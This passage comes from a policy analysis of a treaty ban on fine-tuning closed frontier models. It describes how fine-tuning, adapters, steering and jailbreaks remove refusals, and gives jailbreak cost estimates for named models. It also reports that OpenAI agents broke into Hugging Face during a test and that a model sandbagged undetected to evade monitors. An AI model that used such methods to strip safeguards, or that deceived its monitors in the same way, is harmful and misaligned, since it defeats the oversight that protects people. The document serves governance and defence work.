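The underlying standard may be broader. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the test as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with computation as an indicator. A regulator could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals changes its systemic risk, even if it took only ten examples. That is an inference, and it is in tension with the Commission's assurance that most fine-tuning won't trigger the obligations. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and they call for case-by-case assessment.

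#### California and the United Kingdom

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or other modification. Counting this way prevents a developer from staying below the threshold by splitting its training into stages, which MIRI's wording arguably allows. But the duties apply to companies that trained such a model or started to, so they don't appear to cover a customer who uploads a hundred examples to fine-tune one. The duties are also mostly about disclosure. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists published safety frameworks, transparency reports, critical incident reports and whistleblower protection.

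SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess the risks of their models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model. A drafter who wanted to protect a model's refusals could start from that definition, since it describes what happens to the model rather than how much computation is used.

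The United Kingdom has taken another approach for one type of harm. Williams and colleagues describe a planned offence, in the Crime and Policing Bill, that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence depends on what the model was optimised to do, regardless of the size of the training run. This works for a single, clearly illegal use, but safety training teaches models to refuse a much wider range of requests, many of them harmful only in context.

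### Four alternatives to a size limit

#### Forbidding any change to the weights

The simplest rule would prohibit any change to the weights of a model above the cap. It would cover fine-tuning on as few as ten examples as well as direct edits to the weights, and nobody would have to judge the purpose of a change.

Taken literally, a ban on changing a model's weights would also forbid routine engineering. Providers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly alters nearly every weight. A drafter could exempt compression, but would need to specify how much a compressed model may differ from the original.

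A more serious problem is that a rule against changing weights would still let a developer run other versions of the same model that it already has. One is the base model, which has had no safety training. There may also be versions without refusals for research, like the one OpenAI used in its experiments on emergent misalignment. A developer that wanted a model without refusals could use one of these.

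#### Registering the approved weights

An authority could instead keep a list of approved versions and forbid anyone to run an over-cap model that isn't on it. It could identify each version by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different code.

A rule based on a list of approved weights would not need to define training, because it would depend only on whether a set of weights is on the list, no matter how someone made them. A base model would stay off the list unless the authority had a reason to approve it, and a provider could submit a compressed version of a model as a separate entry.

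A hash shows whether two files differ but not by how much, so it can't be used to tell a compressed copy of a model from a copy whose refusals have been removed. Someone would still have to test each version before listing it. The list could also get long. Customers trained hundreds of thousands of models in the first eight months of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning service, and each one still in use would need an entry. MIRI's draft already requires states to keep a register of large groups of AI chips and update it every 90 days, but it has no equivalent for model weights.

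#### Licensing each job

A licensing system would make fine-tuning illegal without advance permission for the particular job. MIRI's draft does this for runs above 10²² FLOP. The authorities may also demand copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's behaviour worries them. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.

*Article IV*, an alternative text on the If Anyone Builds It website, is more lenient about permission. It lets a developer go ahead if the authority hasn't replied within 30 days, although the authority can extend the deadline. This default would be a risky way to protect refusals, because an understaffed authority would approve jobs that nobody had examined.

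The licensing system could be understaffed. Even 200,000 jobs in eight months is more than 800 a day, and MIRI's procedure requires inspectors from two countries on site for each one. Licensing every small job would be feasible only if there were very few of them or if software made most of the decisions, which would make the system resemble the checks providers already run.

A licence to fine-tune would be granted before training, when the authority knows only the data and the stated purpose. Neither is a good predictor of how training will affect the model's refusals. The licensing rule in *A Narrow Path* wouldn't solve this, because it applies to modifications that increase capabilities, and fine-tuning can remove refusals without increasing capabilities. To be useful, a licence would have to depend on a test of the fine-tuned model.

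#### Testing the resulting model

A rule could let people change a model as long as the result still behaved acceptably. For example, it might forbid releasing a modified version whose refusal rate was more than two percentage points below the original's. This is the only one of the four wordings that measures what the ban is supposed to protect, and it treats accidental and deliberate damage alike.

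Refusal rates are hard to measure reliably. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests in their 2023 experiments. A model that refuses 98% of such requests overall will usually score between about 96.5% and 99.5% on a random set of that size. A two-point rule would therefore need a larger test to avoid sometimes punishing a provider for chance variation. The requests would also have to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train the model to refuse exactly those.

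Passing a safety test is also weaker evidence than failing one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe, and notes that small changes to a test's wording can alter the results considerably. Qi's group showed that a model can look fairly safe until a request contains a secret phrase. The rule could put the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil have proposed for AI safety generally, but the developer would be relying on the same imperfect tests.

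### Boundary cases

The table shows how each rule would treat five techniques for changing what a model does. "Outside" means the rule in its plain form wouldn't apply.

| Technique | MIRI's compute limits | No change to weights | Register of weights | Licence for each job | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Free if the run is small | Unclear unless the rule mentions added weights | Covered if adapters need an entry | Covers training one but not attaching one | Covered |
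| Merged models | Mostly outside | Covered | Covered | Outside unless merging counts as a job | Covered |
| Steering | Outside | Outside | Outside unless entries include software | Outside unless steering counts as a job | Covered if testers use the steered model |
| Long prompts | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Standing instructions only |
| Distillation | Counts only as training for the new model | Outside | Outside unless the new model needs an entry | Covered if training on the outputs needs a licence | Covered if the new model must take the test |

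#### Adapters and merged models

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so a company could argue that it hadn't adjusted "the weights of a trained model", in the language of SB 1047. The hash of the original file would also stay the same. MIRI's wording covers adapters better because it describes parameters as numbers that specify how information moves through a neural network, and an adapter's numbers do that.

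A rule against training wouldn't cover someone who downloads a ready-made adapter, such as the one that removed Llama 3's refusals, and attaches it to the model. The rule therefore has to forbid running the model with an unapproved adapter as well as training one.

Merging combines the weights of models that share a common origin. In the simplest method, an engineer averages them, so a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. If one model has lost its refusals, the merged model may lose some too. Averaging involves no gradients and no search, so it doesn't fit MIRI's definition of training. Trying many proportions and keeping the best looks like a search, even though the result could be the same model. A register avoids this problem because the merged weights aren't on it, even when both originals are.

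#### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, as in the experiments that erased the refusal direction, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. MIRI's draft expressly excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models.

But steering can be mathematically identical to changing a weight. Part of a layer might compute Wx + b, where x is the input, W a table of weights and b a list of fixed numbers called biases. Steering by adding a list v gives Wx + b + v. An engineer who replaces b with b + v gets exactly the same output, yet a rule against changing weights would prohibit replacing b and allow adding v. Similarly, an engineer can erase a direction by changing the weights instead.

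A sensible definition of the ban would cover any persistent change to the computation between the request and the answer, wherever it happens, including changes made by steering software. Customers of a closed model can't steer it unless the provider offers that as a feature, so the rule would mainly bind the provider.

#### Long prompts

In many-shot jailbreaking, someone fills a long prompt with perhaps a hundred sample conversations in which an assistant helps with harmful requests, and the model may then imitate them. Another person could use the same conversations to fine-tune the model.

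MIRI's draft names prompting as something that doesn't change a model's parameters, and parameter changes seem the right place to draw the line. A treaty could hardly forbid long prompts without forbidding much of what people use these models for, such as summarising a book. A prompt also affects only the conversation it appears in, and the provider can filter it. Standing instructions last longer, so a behaviour test should include them.

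A ban should treat prompt tuning as it treats adapters. In prompt tuning, an engineer uses training to find a list of numbers that goes in front of every request in place of a written prompt. The list is used like a prompt, but it comes from the same kind of optimisation as an adapter and can persist just as long.

#### Distillation

Distillation trains another model on the original's answers without changing the original. It is the furthest of the five techniques from fine-tuning the over-cap model, and a rule about that model's weights can't cover it.

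If a developer distills an old model by training a new one on its answers, MIRI's draft would count the computation used to train the new model but not to write the answers. A new model with 8 billion weights could train on about 200 billion tokens of answers before the developer had to report the run. The draft includes data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so the authority could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, but that list applies only above 10²² FLOP.

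Distillation is mainly a way to transfer capabilities. If the original model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the new model can't learn the recipe from its answers, though it can still learn a good deal of ordinary chemistry. The new model will have only the refusals its developer gives it. A ban meant only to preserve the original's safety training could reasonably leave distillation out. If states also want to stop capabilities from spreading, they need a separate rule about outputs, such as one requiring providers to forbid training on their models' answers and to look for customers who collect those answers in bulk.

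### A possible clause

The register seems the best basis for a ban on fine-tuning closed models, if it covers more than the weights file. A clause might read: "No one may run an over-cap model except in a configuration that the authority has registered. A configuration includes the model's weights, any adapter or other trained addition, and any software that alters its internal activity." The authority would test each configuration before registering it, though compressing a model would require only a quick check.

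This wording covers tiny fine-tuning jobs, adapters, merged models and steering without setting a FLOP threshold. It also covers older versions that were never trained to refuse, which a rule about training alone would miss. MIRI's compute limits could remain in place to prevent large capability gains, preferably applied to each model's cumulative compute.

The clause should bind whoever holds the weights. Williams and colleagues expect rules on the original developers to be necessary, partly because the people who modify models are too numerous and varied for a single set of duties. For a closed model, the developer or cloud company is also the only one that can deploy a new configuration.

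As worded, the clause forbids running an unregistered version but not making one. A developer could train a version that doesn't refuse requests and keep it on its own computers, where someone might steal it. States could forbid unregistered training too, but developers would then need permission before trying out a safety fix.

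## What a ban would gain and what it would cost

A fine-tuning ban still lets anyone with an account try to bypass a model's safety training through prompting. The ban therefore adds little safety if prompting works within ten minutes, and more if it takes days. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, some models were near the first case and others nearer the second.

### How much work a prompt attack takes

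The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The answers the testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards.

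The effort varied between systems, from 10 minutes for an expert to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading system to more than 7 hours and a new method for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than most other kinds. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The institute thinks the difference comes mostly from how much work a developer puts into its defences.

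For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined known jailbreaking techniques into several hundred thousand prompts and ran them against four models. They then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. The researchers found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and a skilled one would probably do better.

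A ban on fine-tuning Grok 4.5 would therefore protect refusals that an attacker can already get past for $58. For Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheap fine-tuning job might save an attacker thousands of dollars, so a ban would be worth more. States that want a ban should probably also require decent defences against jailbreak prompts. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard consisting of defences that some developers already use.

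The gap between fine-tuning and prompting is smaller on a hosted service than these figures suggest. Both groups attacked all of a system's safeguards together, including its filters, while a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model removes only the refusals. Their results don't show how much of the 7 hours or the $14,000 was needed to get past the refusals. Davies estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can run without filters, are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

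### What fine-tuning adds to a working prompt

A fine-tuned model's near-perfect compliance is an advantage, but an attacker can also reuse a universal jailbreak. Suppose a project needs 20 answers and each attempt with the jailbreak has a 75% chance of working. The attacker would need about 27 attempts on average, so perfect compliance would save only about seven prompts.

Seven failures matter more when a provider is monitoring use, because each gives the provider another chance to notice the account. The failures may also be concentrated among the most dangerous requests, where retrying doesn't help.

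The persistence of fine-tuning attacks seems a better argument for the ban than their reliability. When someone reports a jailbreak for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes it and tests again. The company also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks. A prompt that works today may fail next month, but nobody can repair a model that an attacker has copied and retrained. The difference is smaller on a hosted service, where the provider can switch off a customer's fine-tuned model.

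Developers fix jailbreaks partly by training the model further, which a total ban would stop. The model's refusals would stay the same while people invented new prompts to get around them, so the ban would protect less each year.

OpenAI's tests give some idea of how well a frozen model might resist jailbreaks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models. If the cyber tests were of the same kind, a frozen model facing prompts designed to beat it might be expected to refuse roughly 59%. Both models would do better in actual use, where filters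 and monitoring add protection.

### Faults that developers find later

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest tasks in the old one and placed decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. A total ban on fine-tuning that covered Sol would have made it illegal to train Sol out of this behavior.

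The comparison doesn't prove that such training would have worked, because Astra is a new model and not a repaired version of Sol. A few days after publication, OpenAI also added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

The main reply is that developers can often contain a fault without changing the weights. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that check the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse, and monitors to Astra that can stop an agent mid-task. A ban would allow all of these measures.

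New training can also introduce faults that a frozen model would not acquire. Astra respects restrictions better than Sol, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, which makes the model harder to monitor.

If the weights might leak, though, the developer would want to make the repair in the weights, ideally by removing the dangerous knowledge altogether. Developers are experimenting with this, which is called unlearning, and one way to do it is by fine-tuning. But *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, warns that further fine-tuning on a small dataset may bring the knowledge back. A ban would protect any unlearning that a developer had finished by the deadline but prevent any more, which is a good reason to give developers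 notice so that they can make their repairs first.

### Finding out what a model could do at worst

Sometimes the direct way for evaluators to learn what a determined attacker could get out of a model is to do what the attacker would do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

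They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without hurting its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on public and internal datasets to search the web while it reasoned. In some of the training tasks, it had to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition problems and reserved the professional-level problems for the final test.

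The released model scored about zero on one set of free-response questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On other biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well on average as OpenAI's o3, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

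Cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on the professional problems rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every version failed every time unless it received hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

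OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the "High" level in either field. Wallace and colleagues caution that their dataset was fairly small and the software around the model was simple. They couldn't afford to fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated the worst those models could do. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

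A test on this scale might exceed even MIRI's more permissive limits. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours, or up to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly twenty times MIRI's ceiling for post-training, or about six times the ceiling if the chips run at a third of full speed.

Evaluators could do some of this without training. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and web browsing. An evaluator can supply a browser, and can get past many refusals with prompts, as Wallace and colleagues did with the rival models. They also used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which doesn't refuse. States could require developers to deposit such a version with the authority before a ban begins.

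Neither substitute shows what extra training would add. In the gpt-oss study it added little beyond compliance and browsing, but OpenAI had to do the training to find that out. Evaluators may also need to train a model to check whether it is hiding an ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests and found no model doing this of its own accord. If one did, brief training on correct answers might reveal the ability even if more prompting did not.

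### Experiments that need training

Much safety research consists of training a model to behave badly in a known way and then studying the result. The work on emergent misalignment, for instance, depended on fine-tuning GPT-4o. The UK AI Security Institute has also trained models to imitate weaker ones, to test methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. Underperformance produced by training was harder to detect than underperformance produced by instructing a model to do badly, and researchers limited to prompts would have missed this difference.

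Researchers could run many of these experiments on models below the cap, and often do, but the findings may not hold for larger models. The institute found that a detector reading a model's activations worked well on small models but was less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task with tools. Size may not be the cause, since the task changed too, but the small-model results clearly weren't enough to show that the detector would work as well on the larger model.

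I think this loss would be moderate in the first year of a ban and serious after several. Researchers would still have many published results to work from at first, but the models above the cap would remain in use, and people would most need to understand the particular faults of those models.

### Customers with specialised models

Customers would lose the ability to adapt a model to their own work. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters to more than those customers, because the original developers are unlikely to have the capacity or knowledge of each industry to do all the adapting.

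Customers have three main substitutes for fine-tuning. They can write better instructions, build software around the model that breaks a task into steps and gives the model tools, or use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them into the prompt. A law firm could use retrieval to supply the relevant cases with each question instead of training the model on a library of them.

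The evidence on how well alternatives to fine-tuning work is indirect but fairly encouraging. OpenAI is shutting down the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in October 2026, and recommends replacing them with newer models without fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best software around a model raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% compared with a minimal setup, though the difference has since narrowed. The gpt-oss study also suggests that a model with extensive general training may gain little from further specialised training.

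None of these is a controlled comparison on a customer's own task. OpenAI's recommendations also rely on a supply of better models, which a compute cap would restrict. Retrieval supplies facts but helps less with skills that are hard to put into words, such as reading lane markings in Grab's street photographs. Retrieval also lengthens prompts, so a customer with millions of routine requests would pay more.

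Some customers fine-tune because a model refuses legitimate work, and a provider can help them by giving different users different levels of access. OpenAI plans to give vetted testers, and later more defenders, access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, while ordinary users face stricter limits. A provider could give a poison-control centre similar access without retraining the model.

### Possible exemptions

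An exemption for safety work would reduce the first three drawbacks. How well it worked would depend on who approved each job and what records they could check.

#### Safety updates by the holder

The authority that registers approved versions of a model could also approve updates to it. The holder would train the update on its own machines and submit the result, and nobody could use it until the authority had tested it. To fix an urgent fault, the holder might deploy the update immediately for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, while the authority tested it. The log for each update should contain the hashes of the old and new weights, all the training data and grading instructions, the computation used and the test results.

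The obvious abuse is to mix capability training with safety training. A developer could train a model on thousands of hard programming tasks, penalise it for exceeding its permissions, and call the result a safety update. The model would probably get better at both respecting its permissions and programming. Even an honest developer may find the two kinds of training hard to separate. OpenAI attributes Astra's better conduct to changes across its training, from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and the same stages also build a model's abilities.

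The authority could reject any update that raised scores on capability tests. It would have to interpret the scores carefully, because a score can rise when a model stops refusing to answer. This partly explains why gpt-oss went from about zero to above the expert baseline on one test. The fairest comparison is between helpful-only versions of the model, which are trained not to refuse, before and after the update. A limit on the total computation used for all updates to one model would also help.

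#### Supervised evaluation

When the UK AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, OpenAI supplied helpful-only versions of its models and switched off some protections so that the testers could probe the others. An exemption from the ban would go further than this precedent by allowing training aimed at the worst case. A government institute should decide what to test and when, because a developer has reasons to test only where it expects good results.

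The log should record every copy of the resulting weights, who used each copy, and whether it was destroyed. OpenAI's internal rules for Astra offer a starting point. They require encryption of the stored weights, tighter access controls, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job. The Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation, so isolation from the internet deserves as much attention as record-keeping.

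This exemption is the most dangerous of the three if abused. The training is meant to make the model more capable of harm, so a rise in capability can't serve as a warning sign. Even after the weights are gone, the developer's staff will remember which methods worked. States could reduce these risks by having the institute's own staff do the training and by forbidding any use of the trained model outside the evaluation.

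#### Approved research

An independent panel, including people with no tie to the developer, could approve experiments in advance. Applicants would have to explain why a model below the cap wouldn't work. They would register the design, data and planned amount of training, then report what they found. The weights would stay with the holder throughout.

A research project can improve the model it studies. The UK AI Security Institute trained open models to be more persuasive and found that this training increased persuasiveness more than making the models bigger did. With the training, some small models rivalled much larger ones. The finding was useful for understanding risk, but the method also shows others how to make a model more persuasive. The panel would need to approve how researchers publish their methods as well as the experiment, and it should turn down projects whose main product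 is a better model.

### The case for a ban and the case for licensing

The case for a ban has to draw on arguments for related limits. MIRI argues for limiting computation on the grounds that nobody can judge a model's capabilities before training it. Similarly, nobody can judge before fine-tuning a model whether it will still refuse harmful requests. A licensing authority would therefore have to rely on imperfect tests of the finished model, which a ban would make unnecessary.

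The UK AI Security Institute makes an argument that would support a temporary ban, though it doesn't advocate one. It argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments time to prepare. On this view, a ban would succeed even if it kept the models' refusals working for only two years.

Williams and colleagues argue for regulating modifications instead. They would set rules for the original developers, which could restrict some kinds of modification. They would add duties for the people who modify models only where those people can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They worry that heavy rules would fall hardest on small firms, and that developers under pressure would restrict more than they need to. Licensing also lets safety training continue, which matters more the longer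 the old models stay in use.

A licensing authority will sometimes approve a model that has lost its refusals, and a ban will sometimes leave a known fault in place. The disagreement is largely about which mistake is worse. While the weights are closed, states can recover from either, by shutting down the unsafe model or by granting an exemption to fix the fault. They would need to shut down an unsafe model quickly, because one with dangerous knowledge could do its damage in a single conversation.

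Customers have better substitutes for fine-tuning than safety researchers and evaluators do. This favours a rule that bars customers from fine-tuning the most dangerous over-cap models but licenses fine-tuning for repairs, evaluation and research under the conditions above. The rule should also have an expiry date, so that states have to check whether the refusals it preserves still prevent any misuse.

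## Enforcing the ban while weights stay closed

To enforce a fine-tuning ban on a model with closed weights, states have to stop the holder's customers and staff from fine-tuning it, and convince other countries that the holder isn't doing it in secret. Stopping customers is easy, and good security practice does much to stop staff. Convincing a rival country is much harder because researchers designed most of the available tools to find training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months, whereas a job that removes refusals can finish in minutes.

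### Customers

Customers can't fine-tune a closed model without the provider's help, so the provider only has to stop accepting fine-tuning jobs. An inspector can check this by opening an ordinary account, uploading a small file and seeing whether the service accepts it. The inspector would need to try every company that hosts the model. Microsoft, for example, also sells access to OpenAI's models.

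A test account wouldn't uncover models trained under private contracts, like the one OpenAI trained for Harvey. The ban should treat such training as fine-tuning by the holder, and the authority would have to look for it in the holder's records.

### The holder's own staff

An engineer who can load the weights into a training program can fine-tune the model, even if the company doesn't offer fine-tuning to customers. Whoever holds the weights therefore has to control which programs can read them and who can start those programs.

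A developer could keep the stored weights encrypted and have the key released automatically only to the approved serving software. Anyone who wanted the weights for another purpose would need approval from two people in different teams. The system would record each use in a log that staff can't edit and send a copy to the authority. Each entry should show who asked, who approved, which program ran, on which machines, and what files it saved. The saved files deserve particular attention because a fine-tuned model or adapter has to be on a disk somewhere to be usable after the machine restarts.

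MIRI's draft agreement has a stronger version, which requires joint American and Chinese approval for larger training runs. Scher and colleagues would also log inspectors' access to training data and forbid them to take storage devices out of the building. A fine-tuning ban could instead require joint approval to decrypt the weights. Unlocking them for an exempted job would take one code from the developer and another from the authority, so neither could start even a small job alone.

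Staff might also try to copy the weights and fine-tune them elsewhere. Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows the copying. At 1 megabyte per second, a model of 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take about 39 hours to transfer. Anthropic already uses such limits to protect its weights.

Colleagues can report violations too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, partly because they need no new technology. It cautions that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A secret project to train a new model would need many people, but an engineer working alone could remove a model's refusals, so access controls probably do more than whistleblowers to prevent that.

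The company that holds the weights also runs all these controls, so if its leaders or their government want a fine-tuned copy, they can approve the job and edit the log.

### Convincing a rival state

Suppose the United States and China both agree to freeze their over-cap models, and each suspects the other of keeping a version without refusals for its military or intelligence services. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither will hand over its weights or its customers' conversations.

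*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together. The inspecting country may be just as dishonest and use its inspections to steal secrets. The problem is manageable because a cheating state wants to stay hidden. Inspectors don't need to catch every violation if the risk of being caught even once is high enough to deter the state.

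The draft agreement requires continuous inspection of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues list on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-runs of work the operator has declared. If these methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. The inspections are meant to rule out large-scale training, so small fine-tuning jobs need no oversight. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, which may be where a state would most want a model that doesn't refuse.

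Researchers have proposed several technical tools for inspections like these. Five of them matter most for a fine-tuning ban.

#### Registering the permitted weights

The holder computes a cryptographic hash of each permitted version of the model and gives it to the authority. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so they stay secret. To check a file of weights on a server later, an inspector has a trusted program hash the file and compare the result with the hashes the authority holds.

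Hashing is a mature technique and takes very little compute, but a matching file on disk doesn't prove that the server used it to answer customers. The operator could attach an adapter to the registered model, or keep the registered file for inspections and load another one. To be useful, the register needs some way to connect the hash to the answers customers receive.

#### Recording data-centre traffic

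Network taps provide the records for that. An optical splitter copies the light passing through a cable, and a small device hashes the copied traffic in batches. Only the hashes leave the data centre. The operator keeps the full traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and must produce any part the inspector later asks for.

The hashes stop the operator from changing its traffic records later without being caught. The operator fails the check if it has lost the traffic behind a hash or produces traffic that doesn't match. To detect anything else, the inspector has to examine what the traffic contained.

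Cankaya tries to avoid relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. An optical splitter can be two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope. The operator gets a copy of whatever the inspector's device sends out and recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving.

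Commercial versions of most of the parts exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Nobody has yet tested the whole system against a hostile state. The draft's goal is to keep the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but these figures are not measurements.

#### Re-running a random sample

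The inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching requests and answers into a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers there run the registered model on each request and check whether it gives the recorded answer. In Cankaya's design, the operator, the inspector and a third party each supply one set of computers, and no verdict leaves the room unless all three agree. The room might need only three racks of equipment.

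Comparing recorded answers with the registered model's answers to the same requests detects altered weights. If the registered model refuses a request but the recorded answer gives instructions, something other than the registered model wrote that answer.

The main technical obstacle is rounding. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 from (1,000 + 4) + 4 but 1,010 from 1,000 + (4 + 4). Different chips and software add in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow until the model picks another word, so an operator caught cheating could blame rounding.

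Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that an inspector can usually reproduce the rounding exactly. The operator has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last of these changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one whole number per step. With all five fixed, repeated runs of models from several developers matched bit for bit, except for some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. Those runs differed because one piece of software, which an operator can avoid, added numbers in whatever order they arrived. If a model chooses words partly at random, the operator also has to record the settings that determine the choice.

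The inspector doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several kinds of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. In a test on part of Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers without an error. So far the experiments have covered only Nvidia chips, and the program doesn't yet handle the design that most leading models use, which uses only some of the weights for each token.

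Exact re-running is sensitive enough to catch an adapter. A hash of the model's activations near the end of its computation depends on nearly everything that came before, so a slight change to the weights should alter it. The one gap is that an operator could answer from a fine-tuned copy, also run the registered model on the same request, and report the registered model's activations. The record would then pass whenever both models wrote the same answer. This seems tolerable, because the harm from a model without refusals comes from the answers that differ.

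Approximate methods are less certain to work here. *DiFR* (2025) compares answers without requiring the arithmetic to match exactly. It can detect whether a provider has compressed a model's weights to four bits each, almost without error, from 300 tokens. That test doesn't show whether the method would detect a fine-tuned copy, which might differ much less from the original on ordinary requests.

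Re-running takes little compute because a small sample is enough. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, at 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would occupy about three large server processors. Imitating another chip's rounding probably multiplies that by ten or more. With a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the operator ran the right model, the sealed room would be unnecessary. But one such system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model of 13 billion weights. At that speed, 5,000 proofs would occupy one chip for about 46 days.

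#### Limiting bandwidth between chips

Machines training a large model together must constantly exchange the corrections they calculate, while machines running a finished model can each answer requests on their own. Limiting the traffic between machines could therefore block large training runs without disturbing ordinary use. Training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic as running it.

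Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this idea on two machines with two A100 chips each, in a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. Training Llama 3.1 8B across both machines for 400 steps sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between them, as did training a smaller model of a different design. Answering text requests used about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation reached about 700 kilobytes per second. All the permitted work therefore stayed under a limit of 1 megabyte per second, except when a machine first loaded its model.

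They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine works alone and shares its results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second, easily enough to set off the alarm.

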